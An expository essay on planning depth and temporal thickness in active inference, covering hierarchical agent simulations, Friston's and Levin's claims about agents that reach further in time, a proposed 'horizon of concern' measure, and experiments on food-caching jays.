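Temporal depth, in this narrow sense, means that the model includes transitions from one step to the next. A model that only classifies photographs doesn't need transitions. Friston, Heins and colleagues built a model without them that recognises handwritten digits. Its four levels cover progressively larger parts of the image. Because the levels differ in spatial scale and not in speed, they don't count towards hierarchical depth as defined here.

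None of the four is the planning depth. An agent can use transitions to predict what will happen next without using those predictions to compare policies.

### Stable beliefs and thick plans

Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, a paper about self-awareness, treat the stability of higher-level beliefs and temporal thickness as separate properties. Beliefs at higher levels are more stable because they concern things that change slowly. Temporal thickness is how far into the future and the past an agent can project "my course of action and its consequences". Limanowski and Friston allow that slow upper levels may come with plans that reach further.

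Suppose an animal's upper level infers the season from the length of the day, while its lower level plans three hours ahead. In autumn, the upper level's state makes the animal prefer gathering nuts to resting, so it has food in January even though it never evaluated any outcome that far ahead. Another animal might gather nuts because it compared a winter with a store of nuts to a winter without one. If both learned that food would be plentiful this winter, the second animal would have a reason to stop, while the first would continue for as long as the season made it prefer gathering.

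The first animal might even predict that winter is coming. But if it treated winter as the same whatever it did, the forecast would add the same amount to every policy's score and so would not affect its choices.

Simulations already described show that an agent can have either stability or thickness without much of the other. The simulated reader has two levels and looks one action ahead at each. The previous section's rat, which found its way around a barrier of shock squares, has a single level and a planning depth of four.

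### When upper levels extend planning

The agent in the 125-step model can plan so far ahead because every level has its own actions. If the top two levels had no actions, the agent would still have beliefs about states that last 25 steps, but it would plan only five steps ahead.

To pursue a distant goal, the upper level needs preferences as well as actions. If the agent has no preference among upper-level outcomes, its upper-level policies can differ in score only by how much it would learn from them, so the upper level can extend a search for information but can't pursue a goal. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, all 32 policies have the same score and the softmax gives each a probability of 1/32.

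Lower levels don't need fixed preferences of their own. Friston and colleagues note in *Deep temporal models and active inference* that modellers usually confine preferences to the highest levels and leave lower levels to reduce uncertainty. In the reading model, the only outcome the reader disfavours is being told that her answer is wrong, which she treats as about 55 times less likely than any other feedback. This upper-level preference keeps her from answering before she is fairly sure. Her eye movements within a word serve only to identify the word.

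An upper-level choice can also become a lower-level goal. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), the upper level might choose to move to B. This choice becomes a preferred state at the lower level, which then plans the movements to get there.

Levels that only track the world can't replace the comparison of policies, however slowly they change. Priorelli and Stoianov (2025), in *Deep Hybrid Models*, simulated an agent that picks up a moving tool and uses it to reach a moving ball. Because minimising variational free energy does not amount to planning, they added a level that compares policies by expected free energy.

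### An upper level that controls exploration

In *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference*, Marković, Goschke and Kiebel (2020) simulated an agent whose upper level does have policies and preferences. The agent played in segments of five trials. On each trial, it chose one of four options and received a blue point, a red point or nothing. It succeeded in a segment if it collected at least four points of one colour.

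The chances of getting each colour depended on a hidden context, which changed every five segments. The six contexts formed three pairs. The two contexts in a pair differed only in the fourth option, which gave a point every time in one and never in the other, so trying it revealed which of the two the agent was in. Exploring helped when the fourth option gave points, but otherwise it wasted trials, and the agent did better to stick with an option that gave a point 80% of the time.

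At the lower level, the agent compared all $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences of choices for a segment. At the upper level, it had two policies, to count epistemic value in the next segment or to ignore it, and it preferred success (scored 2) to failure (scored −2). The upper level therefore influenced which options the agent chose only by changing how the lower level weighed information against points.

Marković and colleagues ran 100 copies of this agent for 200 segments each and compared them with agents that always or never counted epistemic value. At first, the agent expected a one-in-five chance that the context would change after any segment. Where exploring helped, it did as well as the agent that always counted epistemic value. It did only slightly better than that agent in the other contexts, where many copies never learned to stop exploring. Marković and colleagues then gave the agent a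 more precise expectation that a context would last about five segments, and 90 of the 100 copies learned to explore less where it didn't help. The agent also began to adjust before the first trial of a new context, when it had not yet seen any evidence of the change.

The agent showed this anticipation while evaluating only one segment, or five trials, ahead at the upper level. It kept a running estimate of how long the present context had left, and when the estimate ran low, a one-segment forecast was enough. Searching all 25 trials of a context in a flat model would have meant comparing $4^{25}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$, but the hierarchy did not perform an equivalent search with less computation. Marković and colleagues say that their model makes little use of its hierarchy so far, and suggest an extension in which agents could plan a path through the contexts themselves.

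### Learning the levels from data

Modellers designed every level of the reading and meta-control models by hand, but the renormalising models in *From pixels to planning* build their own levels. They are named after renormalisation in physics, which repeatedly replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the features of interest.

Given a sequence such as a video, the procedure divides each frame into blocks of pixels and records every distinct pattern in a block, along with the transitions between patterns. It then groups neighbouring blocks in space and successive pairs in time, and treats each distinct group as a single state of the next level up. Each level halves the length of the sequence, so a state at level $L$ lasts for $2^{L-1}$ steps at the bottom, which is four steps at level 3 and would be 512 at level 10. The method suits data in which events depend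 mostly on their neighbours in space and time. A three-level model trained on a recording of jazz piano compressed it into 16 events, each lasting one bar.

Friston and colleagues also used the method to play simple versions of the games Pong and Breakout. For Pong, they took 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024, selecting only stretches that ran from one hit to the next without a miss. A personal computer built a three-level model from these in about 18 seconds. The model's top level had 233 events, each four steps long.

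The agent planned only at the top level, reasoning backward from a goal as described in the previous section. From nearly every event, it could find a path to a hit within 16 events, or 64 steps at the bottom level. The lower levels turned the chosen event into a prediction of what the screen would show, and the agent moved the paddle to make the prediction come true. In the reported run, it did not miss the ball, even with random errors added to its movements. In Breakout, which has more possible configurations, it missed occasionally and recovered.

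The 64 steps are a distance to a goal, not a planning depth, as in the earlier example of reasoning backward. The agent's competence also depends heavily on how Friston and colleagues chose the training data. They left out the failures, so the model could represent only sequences that lead to a hit, and some of the agent's preference for hitting the ball was already built into its model of what can happen. They call such models brittle because the agent cannot respond to events it has never encountered. After a miss, the Breakout agent had to wait until the game returned to a situation it recognised.

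*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan, 2026) describes an agent that learns both upper-level states and upper-level actions. A successor representation records, for each state, how often the agent expects to later visit every other state. The agent uses these records to group low-level states into abstract ones. It then plans at the lower level to learn abstract actions that lead from one abstract state to another, and uses those actions to plan at the upper level. How long an upper-level step lasts, and so how far ahead the agent plans, therefore depends partly on what the agent has learned about its environment.

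## Friston's and Levin's claims about agents that reach further in time

Modellers can choose a simulated agent's planning depth and number of levels. Karl Friston and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, make bolder claims about real organisms. Both hold that more sophisticated systems deal with longer stretches of time, but Friston focuses on how much time a system's generative model spans, and Levin on how distant its goals are.

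### From persisting to being an agent

Friston (2018) begins *Am I Self-Conscious?* with what it takes for anything to persist. A drop of oil in water holds together, so repeated measurements give much the same diameter, whereas a drop of ink disperses and leaves nothing to measure. Living things are like the oil because they keep returning to a small set of characteristic states, such as the phases of a breath or the routine of a Monday morning.

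On average, such a system moves towards the states it is most likely to occupy, which amounts to keeping surprise low. Friston concludes that anything that persists is, in effect, inferring the causes of what it senses. He extends this to natural selection, which tests different phenotypes against an environment and keeps the ones that fit. A later paper, *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, says only that we can describe simple systems as if they had beliefs.

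If inference is this common, it can't be what separates a virus from a vegan, to use Friston's example, because both persist and minimise surprise. Friston proposes that they differ in whether they can infer the consequences of their actions. Consequences come after an action, so a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future. The model must also extend into the past, because the present has to lie within its span. Friston calls this extension temporal thickness. An agent that remembers ten steps and predicts one therefore has a fairly thick model but a planning depth of one.

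Friston then argues that such a system will take the actions with the lowest expected surprise, because a system whose actions failed to minimise surprise could not go on existing. He treats expected surprise as another name for expected free energy, so this is the same rule that active inference agents use to compare policies. He calls a system an agent if it has evolved a thick model and chooses its actions in this way.

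A vegan reading a menu can compare what would follow from each order, but a virus can't make such comparisons. Viruses still adapt as a population, because variants that suit their hosts spread and others die out. That selection takes place in the present among many viruses, whereas the vegan's takes place within one system, among futures that have not happened. Natural selection is not an agent on this account, because it lowers surprise without evaluating how much surprise to expect from alternative ways of evolving.

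An agent that considers the consequences of its actions does need a model of the future. The claim that a system must choose actions by expected surprise in order to persist is weaker, because a system can keep surprise low without comparing possible futures. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe how a bacterium finds food by swimming in a straight line and occasionally tumbling into a new random direction. It tumbles more often when conditions get worse, which requires comparing the present with the recent past but not predicting where each direction would lead. Even a system with a temporally thick model could forecast well and still act on reflex.

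Friston's argument also sets no minimum for how far ahead an agent must plan. The simulated rat that planned one move ahead in the T-shaped maze inferred the consequences of its actions and compared their expected free energy, so it would qualify as an agent, as the vegan does. The argument distinguishes systems that evaluate some of the future from those that evaluate none. It gives no reason to rank agents by how much of the future they evaluate, although Friston treats temporal thickness as a matter of degree.

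In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues later divided behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional. They defined intentional behaviour by inductive planning, or reasoning backward from a goal. The categories depend on how an agent selects its actions, so evaluating more steps doesn't by itself move an agent into a higher category.

### Return time and the 17-year cicada

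Friston suggests a second marker of thickness, which is how long a system takes to return to the same states. His own examples are the latte he has in the park every morning and the midnight mass he goes to every Christmas. A virus is unlikely to have a yearly cycle, or even to last a year. If this marker worked, it would be useful because an observer could measure it without knowing the system's model.

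The 17-year cicada is a difficult case for using return time to measure how far ahead an agent plans. Young cicadas spend 17 years underground, then emerge together, mate and die within weeks. The return time from one mating season to the next is 17 years, compared with one year between the midnight masses in Friston's example. Yet the insect doesn't need to compare possible futures to follow this cycle. An internal counter that advanced once a year and triggered emergence at 17 would be enough.

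An individual oak comes into leaf every spring for centuries, so it has as long a return time as the churchgoer. A defender of the marker could object to the cicada example because each cicada emerges only once and the cycle belongs to the lineage, but that objection doesn't apply to the oak. Planning depth can also change while return time stays the same. In the T-shaped maze, the simulated rat returned to the centre at the start of every trial, whether it planned one move ahead or two.

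There is a mathematical reason why the marker fails. Suppose time comes in steps, and a system keeps revisiting its characteristic states with constant probabilities, which is roughly the kind of system Friston has in mind. By a standard result in probability theory, Kac's lemma, the mean number of steps between visits to a state is one divided by the state's probability:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{1}{p} = e^{-\ln p}$$

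Someone who spends one hour a year at midnight mass is there for one of the year's 8,760 hours, so the mean return time is 8,760 hours. For a daily hour-long coffee break, it is 24 hours. If $p$ is the probability of being in a state, the mean return time is $1/p$, or $e^{-\ln p}$, and the exponent $-\ln p$ is the state's surprise. Mean return time is therefore equivalent to surprise, which on Friston's account even a virus minimises, so it can't be used to tell whether a system also evaluates expected surprise. It also depends on how narrowly the observer defines the state. For anyone who also goes to church in the summer, "in church" has a shorter return time than "at midnight mass".

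The pattern of returns might still contain information that their average omits. Friston mentions the temporal structure of a system's movement through its states, but he offers the marker as a heuristic and does not say which patterns would indicate planning.

### The further step to consciousness

Friston identifies consciousness with inference about one's own future. On this view, the vegan is conscious and the virus isn't, and a person's model becomes thinner during sleep. He notes that people who have lost consciousness respond to stimulation only with reflexes, which deal with the here and now. Limanowski and Friston also tie the degree of consciousness to how far an agent's plans extend, rather than to how stable its slower beliefs are. But anaesthesia takes away perception, memory and deliberate movement along with planning, so its effects don't show that consciousness depends on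 planning in particular.

*Holographic Duality and the Physics of Consciousness* raises a more basic objection. Place and grid neurons, which track an animal's position, code time in a way that might supply temporal thickness, but it is hard to see why an AI with a similar architecture would suddenly become conscious. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* treats thick simulation as one of several preconditions for consciousness, and looks for further properties in how a nervous system integrates and shares information. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, judges that accounts based on active inference alone are still preliminary and need more detail about mechanisms.

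Friston's later work also allows a weaker reading. In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston (2021) recommend that researchers treat correlates of consciousness as necessary but not sufficient conditions when they assess controversial cases. If thickness is such a correlate, a thick model wouldn't establish consciousness, though a thin one would count against it. *Conscious active inference I* (2025) still makes the stronger identification. It equates conscious agents with those that have temporal and counterfactual depth, and adds that they must simulate possible futures within a few hundred milliseconds.

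The argument that agents need a model of the future doesn't depend on any of Friston's claims about consciousness.

### Levin's boundary around goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) starts from the question of how cells come to act as one individual. He answers that parts form an individual to the extent that they work together towards the same goals. He uses "goal" in an engineer's sense, for a state that a feedback system acts to bring about, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. Nobody has to be aware of the goal. For example, an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a limb cut at any point, and growth stops when the limb is complete. Tadpoles with facial organs in the wrong places still develop largely normal frog faces, because the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths until they reach the right arrangement.

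Levin defines the boundary of an individual as the most distant set of events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. He calls this boundary a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use in relativity. His diagram has space on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, with memory extending down into the past and anticipation up into the future.

Both parts of the definition matter, because an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century from now without trying to regulate it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), a later statement of the framework, similarly explains that the distances in the diagram represent the size of a system's goals, not how far away it can sense things.

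Levin compares a tick, a dog and a human. The tick senses and acts only on what is right next to it, with little memory or anticipation. The dog remembers a good deal but plans very little. Humans have memories that last about a hundred years, can anticipate events decades ahead and sometimes try to change conditions across the whole planet. Some worry about the fate of the sun and so work towards long-distance space travel. Their goal is billions of years away, much further than they could plan step by step.

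The figures for how far a dog can care are imprecise. Levin writes in one place that a dog can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks, and in another he mentions the adjacent town and next month. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, uses 100 miles and two months. All of these could be true, since each is outside the dog's boundary, but none is an estimate of the boundary itself. Levin calls his scheme semi-quantitative and accepts that identifying a system's goals takes difficult experimental work.

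### Cancer and the "temporal horizon of concern"

Levin applies the idea to cancer. Cells in a healthy body exchange signals through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighboring cells. Together, the cells maintain organs for up to about 100 years, often much longer than any one of them lives. A cell that loses these connections goes back to behaving like a single-celled organism. It multiplies as much as it can, moves wherever conditions are best for it and treats the rest of the body as its environment. This may kill the host within a year, and the cancer cells die too.

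Levin describes a cell's turn to cancer as a shrinking of its "temporal horizon of concern" from decades to about a year. Its concern also shrinks in space, from the body to the cell's own surface. He thinks cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones. Both work only for themselves, but a healthy cell's self is much larger.

Experiments support the part of this account about communication. Levin reports that changing the voltage across the membranes of certain cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in tadpoles with normal genes. The opposite change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours.

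These experiments didn't measure a time horizon, however, and Levin's two figures describe different things. The 100 years is how long the body keeps repairing itself, while the one year is how soon a tumour may kill. A thermostat might keep a house at 20°C for 30 years by responding only to the present temperature. If a fault then made it start a fire within a week, that wouldn't mean its horizon had shrunk from 30 years to a week. Levin recognises part of the problem when he says that the longer timescale belongs to the collective and not to its cells. But the collective, like the thermostat, could maintain an organ just by repairing damage as it occurs.

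The one-year figure is also hard to reconcile with how cancer cells behave. If they evaluated outcomes a year ahead and preferred to survive, they would avoid killing their host within that year. Their behaviour suggests that they either look less far ahead or don't evaluate future outcomes at all.

### What an agent cares about and what it can reach

Levin's 2019 definition combines what a system can measure with what it tries to regulate. Doctor and colleagues distinguish an agent's care light cone, which contains the states it cares about, from its physical light cone, which contains the past states that could have influenced it and the future states it could reach from the present. They define stress as the gap between the present state and the best one, and care as concern for relieving stress.

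The range of things an agent cares about and the range it can affect need not contain each other. Someone can care about a friend's operation on another continent without being able to affect it. The same person may not care what happens on the next street, though they could easily walk there. Doctor and colleagues are particularly interested in the Bodhisattva vow, by which some Buddhists commit themselves to the welfare of all sentient beings throughout space and time. Anyone who sincerely takes the vow cares about far more than they could ever affect.

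Pezzulo and Levin also give figures for a single cell, whose goals extend further in time than its direct influence on its surroundings, but less far in space. Its goals cover microns of space and minutes of memory and anticipation, while its direct influence works over millimetres and milliseconds.

The distinction is useful, but Doctor and colleagues don't always keep to it. They also describe care as practical concern, the willingness and ability to spend energy on monitoring and controlling something. By that standard, the friend's operation lies outside the care light cone, because no amount of effort would change the outcome. The vow would then enlarge the cone only as far as it changed what a person could do.

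### Do the two measures connect?

Friston writes about models and bases consciousness on thickness, while Levin writes about goals and, apart from a few closing remarks, sets consciousness aside. Their measures can also give different results for the same system. The cells regrowing an axolotl's limb have a goal that is huge compared with a single cell and takes weeks to reach, so Levin gives them a large light cone. But they could reach that goal by repeatedly correcting the difference between the present limb and a complete one. If that is all they do, they never compare alternative futures, and Friston's argument gives no reason to call them agents. Similarly, a simulated agent that uses inductive planning can have a distant goal but a short planning depth.

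No paper appears to derive either measure, planning depth or the light cone, from the other. Pezzulo and Levin come closest. They describe evolution as a progression from simple, reactive models to hierarchical and temporally deep ones, and they treat the growth of the light cone as an increase in the distance and time over which organisms can predict and control events. They describe this connection in words but give no equation for converting planning depth into a light cone.

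Pezzulo and Levin propose a formal ingredient, the Markov blanket, which is the set of states through which a system and its environment influence each other. They say the blanket describes a system's ability to model and control its environment, and so determines the span of its light cone. But a blanket only separates the inside of a system from the outside, so two agents with identical sensors and limbs could have the same blanket even if one plans one step ahead and the other plans ten.

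Pezzulo and Levin also give the light cone dimensions beyond space and time, including the complexity of a system's goals, the variety of ways it can pursue them and the range of other beings it cares about. These dimensions don't have to grow together. A honey bee may navigate over a large area but have limited temporal depth. An agent's planning horizon would therefore measure only part of its light cone.

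*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* calculates the light cones of simulated cells as they build a tissue. It defines a cell's light cone as the farthest distance that the cell can use as a target for its later activity, and finds that the cones initially grow when cells share stress with their neighbours. This light cone is a distance in space, so it doesn't measure how far ahead a cell plans.

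*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) uses the light cone together with the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference. Fields and colleagues prove that no system can fully determine its own capacity to observe, and infer that its environment can assess its light cone better than the system can. That would be a reason to measure the light cone from outside rather than ask people how far ahead they care. However, the same theorem implies that an outside observer cannot fully determine another system's capacities either. The paper does not calculate a light cone from a generative model.

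Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, does derive a measure of time from active inference, but it measures the felt width of the present moment. He equates this width with the risk term of expected free energy. In the earlier example of the snack and the meal, an agent looking one step ahead would have a felt present of 2.30 if it expected nothing and 0.36 if it expected the meal. The width differs more than sixfold, although the planning depth is one in both cases.

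A derivation of the light cone would have to use an agent's preferences as well as the span of its model. It would need a rule for deciding when a preference about a later time affects what the agent does now.

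## Whether planning further ahead means caring further ahead

A preference about next year can affect what an agent does today only if the agent's present options lead to different outcomes next year and the agent takes those outcomes into account. Neither Friston nor Levin gives a formula for this. The definition below, reconstructed from the equations of active inference, puts how far ahead an agent cares on the same scale as how far ahead it plans.

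### A test for concern

Let $C_k$ be the agent's prior preferences over outcomes $k$ steps from now, and let $P(u)$ be the probability that it takes action $u$ now. Replace $C_k$ with different preferences $C'_k$, and leave everything else alone, including the agent's beliefs, its planning depth and its preferences for every other step. The horizon of concern, $K$, is the largest $k$ for which such a change affects what the agent does now:

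$$K = \max\{k : P(u \mid C'_k) \neq P(u \mid C_k) \text{ for some action } u \text{ and some permitted } C'_k\}$$

If no step passes the test, $K$ is zero. A permitted change can strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference the agent already has, but it can't create a preference between outcomes the agent ranked equally. Without this restriction, an agent would count as caring about any time it could be made to care about.

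Many models use a single set of preferences for all steps. Testing such a model means giving each step its own copy of the set and changing one copy at a time.

In the earlier choice between a snack at the first step and a meal at the third, an agent with a planning depth of three favours the meal by 3.5 to 1. If it becomes indifferent about the third step only, it favours the snack by 2 to 1, so $K$ is 3. Changing its preferences for the second step has no effect, because both paths bring nothing at that step.

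| Planning depth | Steps at which preferences matter | Horizon of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 and 3 | 3 |

(The last row assumes that nothing follows the meal on either path.)

The horizon of concern never exceeds the planning depth in this table, and the equations explain why. Preferences enter expected free energy through one term per step, the average log preference of the predicted outcomes. Replacing $C_k$ therefore changes the score of a policy $\pi$ by

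$$\Delta G(\pi) = -\sum_{o} q(o_k = o \mid \pi)\,\big[\ln C'_k(o) - \ln C_k(o)\big]$$

if $k$ is within the planning depth $H$. If $k$ is greater than $H$, the score doesn't include step $k$ at all, so no policy's score changes and neither do the probabilities of present actions. Hence $K \leq H$.

The formula also shows how $K$ can be smaller than $H$. If every policy predicts the same outcomes at step $k$, that step changes every score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. Even when the predicted outcomes differ, the difference affects the agent's current action only if it depends on that action. For example, an agent might evaluate ten rounds of a game in which no round affects the next. Its planning depth is ten, but its first move depends only on its preferences about the first round.

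The bound applies to agents that make each choice by scoring policies step by step. An agent that also used learned estimates of how good later situations are could respond to preferences about times it never evaluates, as long as those estimates were updated when the preferences changed. The bound also doesn't apply to agents that reason backward from a goal, because changing the goal can change their next move even when the goal lies beyond the steps they score.

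Operations researchers use a related idea to decide how far ahead to schedule. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, calls a planning horizon a forecast horizon if its near-term decisions would stay optimal whatever prices came later. Any longer planning horizon is then also a forecast horizon.

A forecast horizon depends on the problem, while the horizon of concern also depends on how the agent plans. In the snack example, the shortest forecast horizon is three steps. An agent that plans two steps ahead takes the snack even though it prefers the meal. Planning one step further would extend its concern to the meal, but planning beyond the third step would add nothing.

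### Forecasts without preferences

An agent can also predict far ahead and be indifferent to what it predicts. A forecaster might have a planning depth of ten days and a small store of grain. If it feasts, it will be fed tomorrow and hungry for the next nine days, whereas if it rations the grain, it will be hungry tomorrow and fed for the next nine. Its preferences for tomorrow are 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry, and for every later day they are 0.5 each.

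The forecaster correctly predicts the nine hungry days but still favours feasting by 9 to 1, because its horizon of concern is one day. Extending its first-day preferences to the second day would make the odds even, and extending them to all ten days would make it favour rationing by about 43 million to 1. Neither change would alter its forecasts or planning depth.

Distant outcomes can still influence such an agent through epistemic value, which doesn't depend on $C$. The agent might choose a policy because it would learn something on the tenth day, even though it has no preference about what it finds. Planning depth can therefore affect behaviour without any concern in the sense defined here.

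In a living creature, planning far ahead is some evidence of caring far ahead. Evaluating distant outcomes takes time and energy, so natural selection should tend to remove the ability if it never affects behaviour. But long forecasts can also serve short-term preferences. For example, a broker can earn a fee today for predicting next year's harvest without caring whether anyone goes hungry.

### Concern that fades

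An agent that discounts the future gradually, with no cut-off, gives each later step less weight, but never zero. If its present actions lead to different outcomes at every future step, every step passes the test and $K$ is infinite, even though the ten-thousandth step may have no detectable effect on its choice.

A useful measure then needs a threshold. It also needs a fixed size of change, because a strong enough preference could outweigh any discount. One option is to count a step only if making the agent indifferent to it would change the probability of a present action by at least a chosen amount.

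Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and two actions differ only in whether a meal or nothing arrives at step $k$. With the preferences from the snack example, the agent chooses the meal with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.95 \times 0.9^{k-1}}}$$

and would choose it with probability one half if it were indifferent about that step.

| Smallest change that counts | Horizon of concern |
|---|---|
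| 10 percentage points | 15 steps |
| 1 percentage point | 37 steps |
| 0.1 percentage points | 59 steps |

Each tenfold reduction in the threshold adds about 22 steps to the measured horizon without any change in the agent. So saying that one discounting agent cares twice as far ahead as another means little unless the same threshold is used for both.

*Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) also uses a threshold for discounted problems, but applies it to results instead of choices. A forecast horizon is sufficient if planning that far ahead, or any further, gives a result within $\epsilon$ of the result of planning over an infinite future. The two kinds of threshold can give different horizons. When two options are almost equally good, a distant preference might reverse an agent's choice while barely changing its result.

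### Storing food without looking ahead

An action's effects can last well beyond the period the agent cares about. The animal that gathered nuts because the season made it prefer gathering planned only three hours ahead, yet it had food in January. Another animal could store food without planning at all, through a fixed response to shortening days that didn't depend on its preferences. Its planning depth and horizon of concern would both be zero, but natural selection could still preserve the response because animals that stored food would leave more offspring.

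Wild nutcrackers and jays hide thousands of items for hours, days or months and recover at least half of them, according to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023). Part of this behaviour looks like a fixed urge. Clayton and Dickinson found that scrub-jays hide stones when they have no suitable food. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that they also keep hiding food even when recovering it brings them no reward.

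However, an urge to hide food doesn't determine what a bird hides or where, so those choices might still depend on what the bird will need.

### Acting on a need before feeling it

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a future need they don't currently feel, while other animals either follow fixed patterns or respond to what they want now.

In the terms used here, the hypothesis doesn't limit planning depth. An animal could predict tomorrow morning in detail but score it by tonight's wants, as if each $C_k$ were a copy of its present preferences. When full, it would then be indifferent between having breakfast tomorrow and going without. (A modeller could get the same behaviour by keeping the preferences fixed and making the animal unable to predict its own hunger.)

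Raby and colleagues (2007) tested the hypothesis on scrub-jays. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. On six consecutive days, each bird had access to one of two compartments. One compartment always had food for the first two hours and the other never did. Food was freely available for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, and only then, the birds could hide food in both compartments.

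*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that the eight birds in the experiment hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The birds were full when they hid the food. On earlier days they had received only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they had no chance to learn from experience which hiding place would be more useful.

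In a second experiment, one compartment provided peanuts in the morning and the other provided kibble. The birds put more peanuts where they would get kibble, and more kibble where they would get peanuts. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) considers these results inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

The jays' choices can be explained without reference to the next morning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may tend to hide a food wherever they haven't usually found it. Spreading each type of food widely would protect it from thieves that raid only one type. This idea, called compensatory caching, predicts the results of both experiments. Brea and colleagues propose instead that a bird slowly becomes more inclined to hide a food in places where it has felt hungry for that food. Under either explanation, the bird's choice depends on past mornings,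 and its horizon of concern could be zero.

Two other experiments tried to separate present wants from future ones more directly. Correia and colleagues, working with scrub-jays, and Cheke and Clayton, working with Eurasian jays, fed birds one food until they had little desire for it, a state called specific satiety. Amodio and colleagues report that the jays still preferred to hide that food if it was going to be unavailable later. But the birds hid food in several sessions and recovered it in between, so in later sessions they may have repeated what had worked before. This objection doesn't apply to Raby's experiments, which had only one session. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises another objection to the scrub-jay result, from Suddendorf and Corballis, who argued that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become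 more desirable.

Amodio and colleagues designed two experiments in which planning and compensatory caching predict opposite patterns. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days while the food alternated daily, so each compartment had one condition twice and the other once. A bird that counted past meals would favour a different compartment from one that extended the schedule into the coming days.

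Neither explanation was well supported. In the first experiment, which used two foods, a model in which each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the compartments had a posterior probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best planning model and 0.00001 for compensatory caching. In the second experiment, which compared food with no food, a model in which the birds hid equal amounts everywhere had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

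These results are evidence against a large planning effect in this task, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Each experiment tested six birds once each. In the first experiment, one bird hid nothing and another hid a single item. The schedule was also harder to learn than Raby's, in which each compartment stayed the same.

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) repeated Raby's procedure more closely, but the birds hid food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few. Their simulations reproduced the significance level of the main statistical tests only about half the time with samples as small as those in the original experiments, and 85–90% of the time with ten times as many birds. However, a small sample explains a missing effect more easily than a reversed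 one. The result may instead reflect a difference in how the two species hide food.

Brea and colleagues used those simulations to ask whether planning is needed to explain the behaviour. They translated the procedures of 28 published experiments into a common format and ran simulated birds through them. One model had hunger levels, a memory of what it had hidden where and when, and food-hiding tendencies that changed with experience. If a bird found a hiding place empty, for example, it became less likely to use that place again. The other model replayed remembered events before each choice to predict what would follow.

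The model without planning fitted the data at least as well as the one with planning. Its simulated birds adapt to future needs without ever evaluating a future outcome. The experimental results can therefore be explained without planning, though real jays may still plan. Brea and colleagues fitted each model separately to each experiment, because no single setting captured how much the results varied between experiments, so fitting all 28 experiments was a less demanding test than it sounds.

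Scrub-jays also seem not to care how soon they get their food back. *No evidence of temporal preferences* found no difference in how much food they hid for recovery after 1, 25 or 49 hours. A bird that discounted the future steeply should have favoured the shortest delay. The result could mean that the birds value food equally at all three delays, in which case their concern extends at least two days ahead, or that they don't represent the delay at all.

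Results from other animals are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of acting for a future need, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. It also notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests and that some results have failed to replicate.

Raby's experiments remain the strongest evidence from jays against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the birds had no earlier recoveries of stored food to learn from. Even if the birds were planning, the experiments would show concern only for the next morning, while wild jays store food for the winter.

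### Caring about what one cannot change

Someone worried about a friend's operation on another continent may be unable to affect it. The predicted result is then the same under every policy, so their preference about it cancels out of the softmax. The horizon of concern therefore does not measure this kind of caring.

Whether that is a fault depends partly on what it means to want something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the most widely held theory, which treats desires as dispositions to act. On this theory, if Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get some, whether or not she has pleasant feelings about it. The philosopher Galen Strawson separates desires from dispositions to act. Tony Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* supports this separation with the example of desires that no action could help to realise. Milligan argues that concern for other people can make such desires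 serious, even though they may seem too idle to count as real desires.

A defender of the action-based theory could reply that the worried friend would act if they could. The horizon of concern could be defined in a similar way, so that a preference counts if it would change the agent's behaviour when the agent had an action that affected the outcome. Milligan warns against making such conditions too broad. If "would act if able" is enough, then anyone with a desire automatically has a disposition to act, and the theory can't be wrong.

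In a simulated agent, the modeller doesn't need a hypothetical action, because they can look at $C$ and find the last step at which the agent has any preference. $K$ is therefore limited by the span of the agent's preferences as well as by the planning depth. The forecaster with the grain plans further ahead than their preferences extend. Someone who took the Bodhisattva vow would have preferences extending far beyond their planning depth, since the vow covers all beings throughout time.

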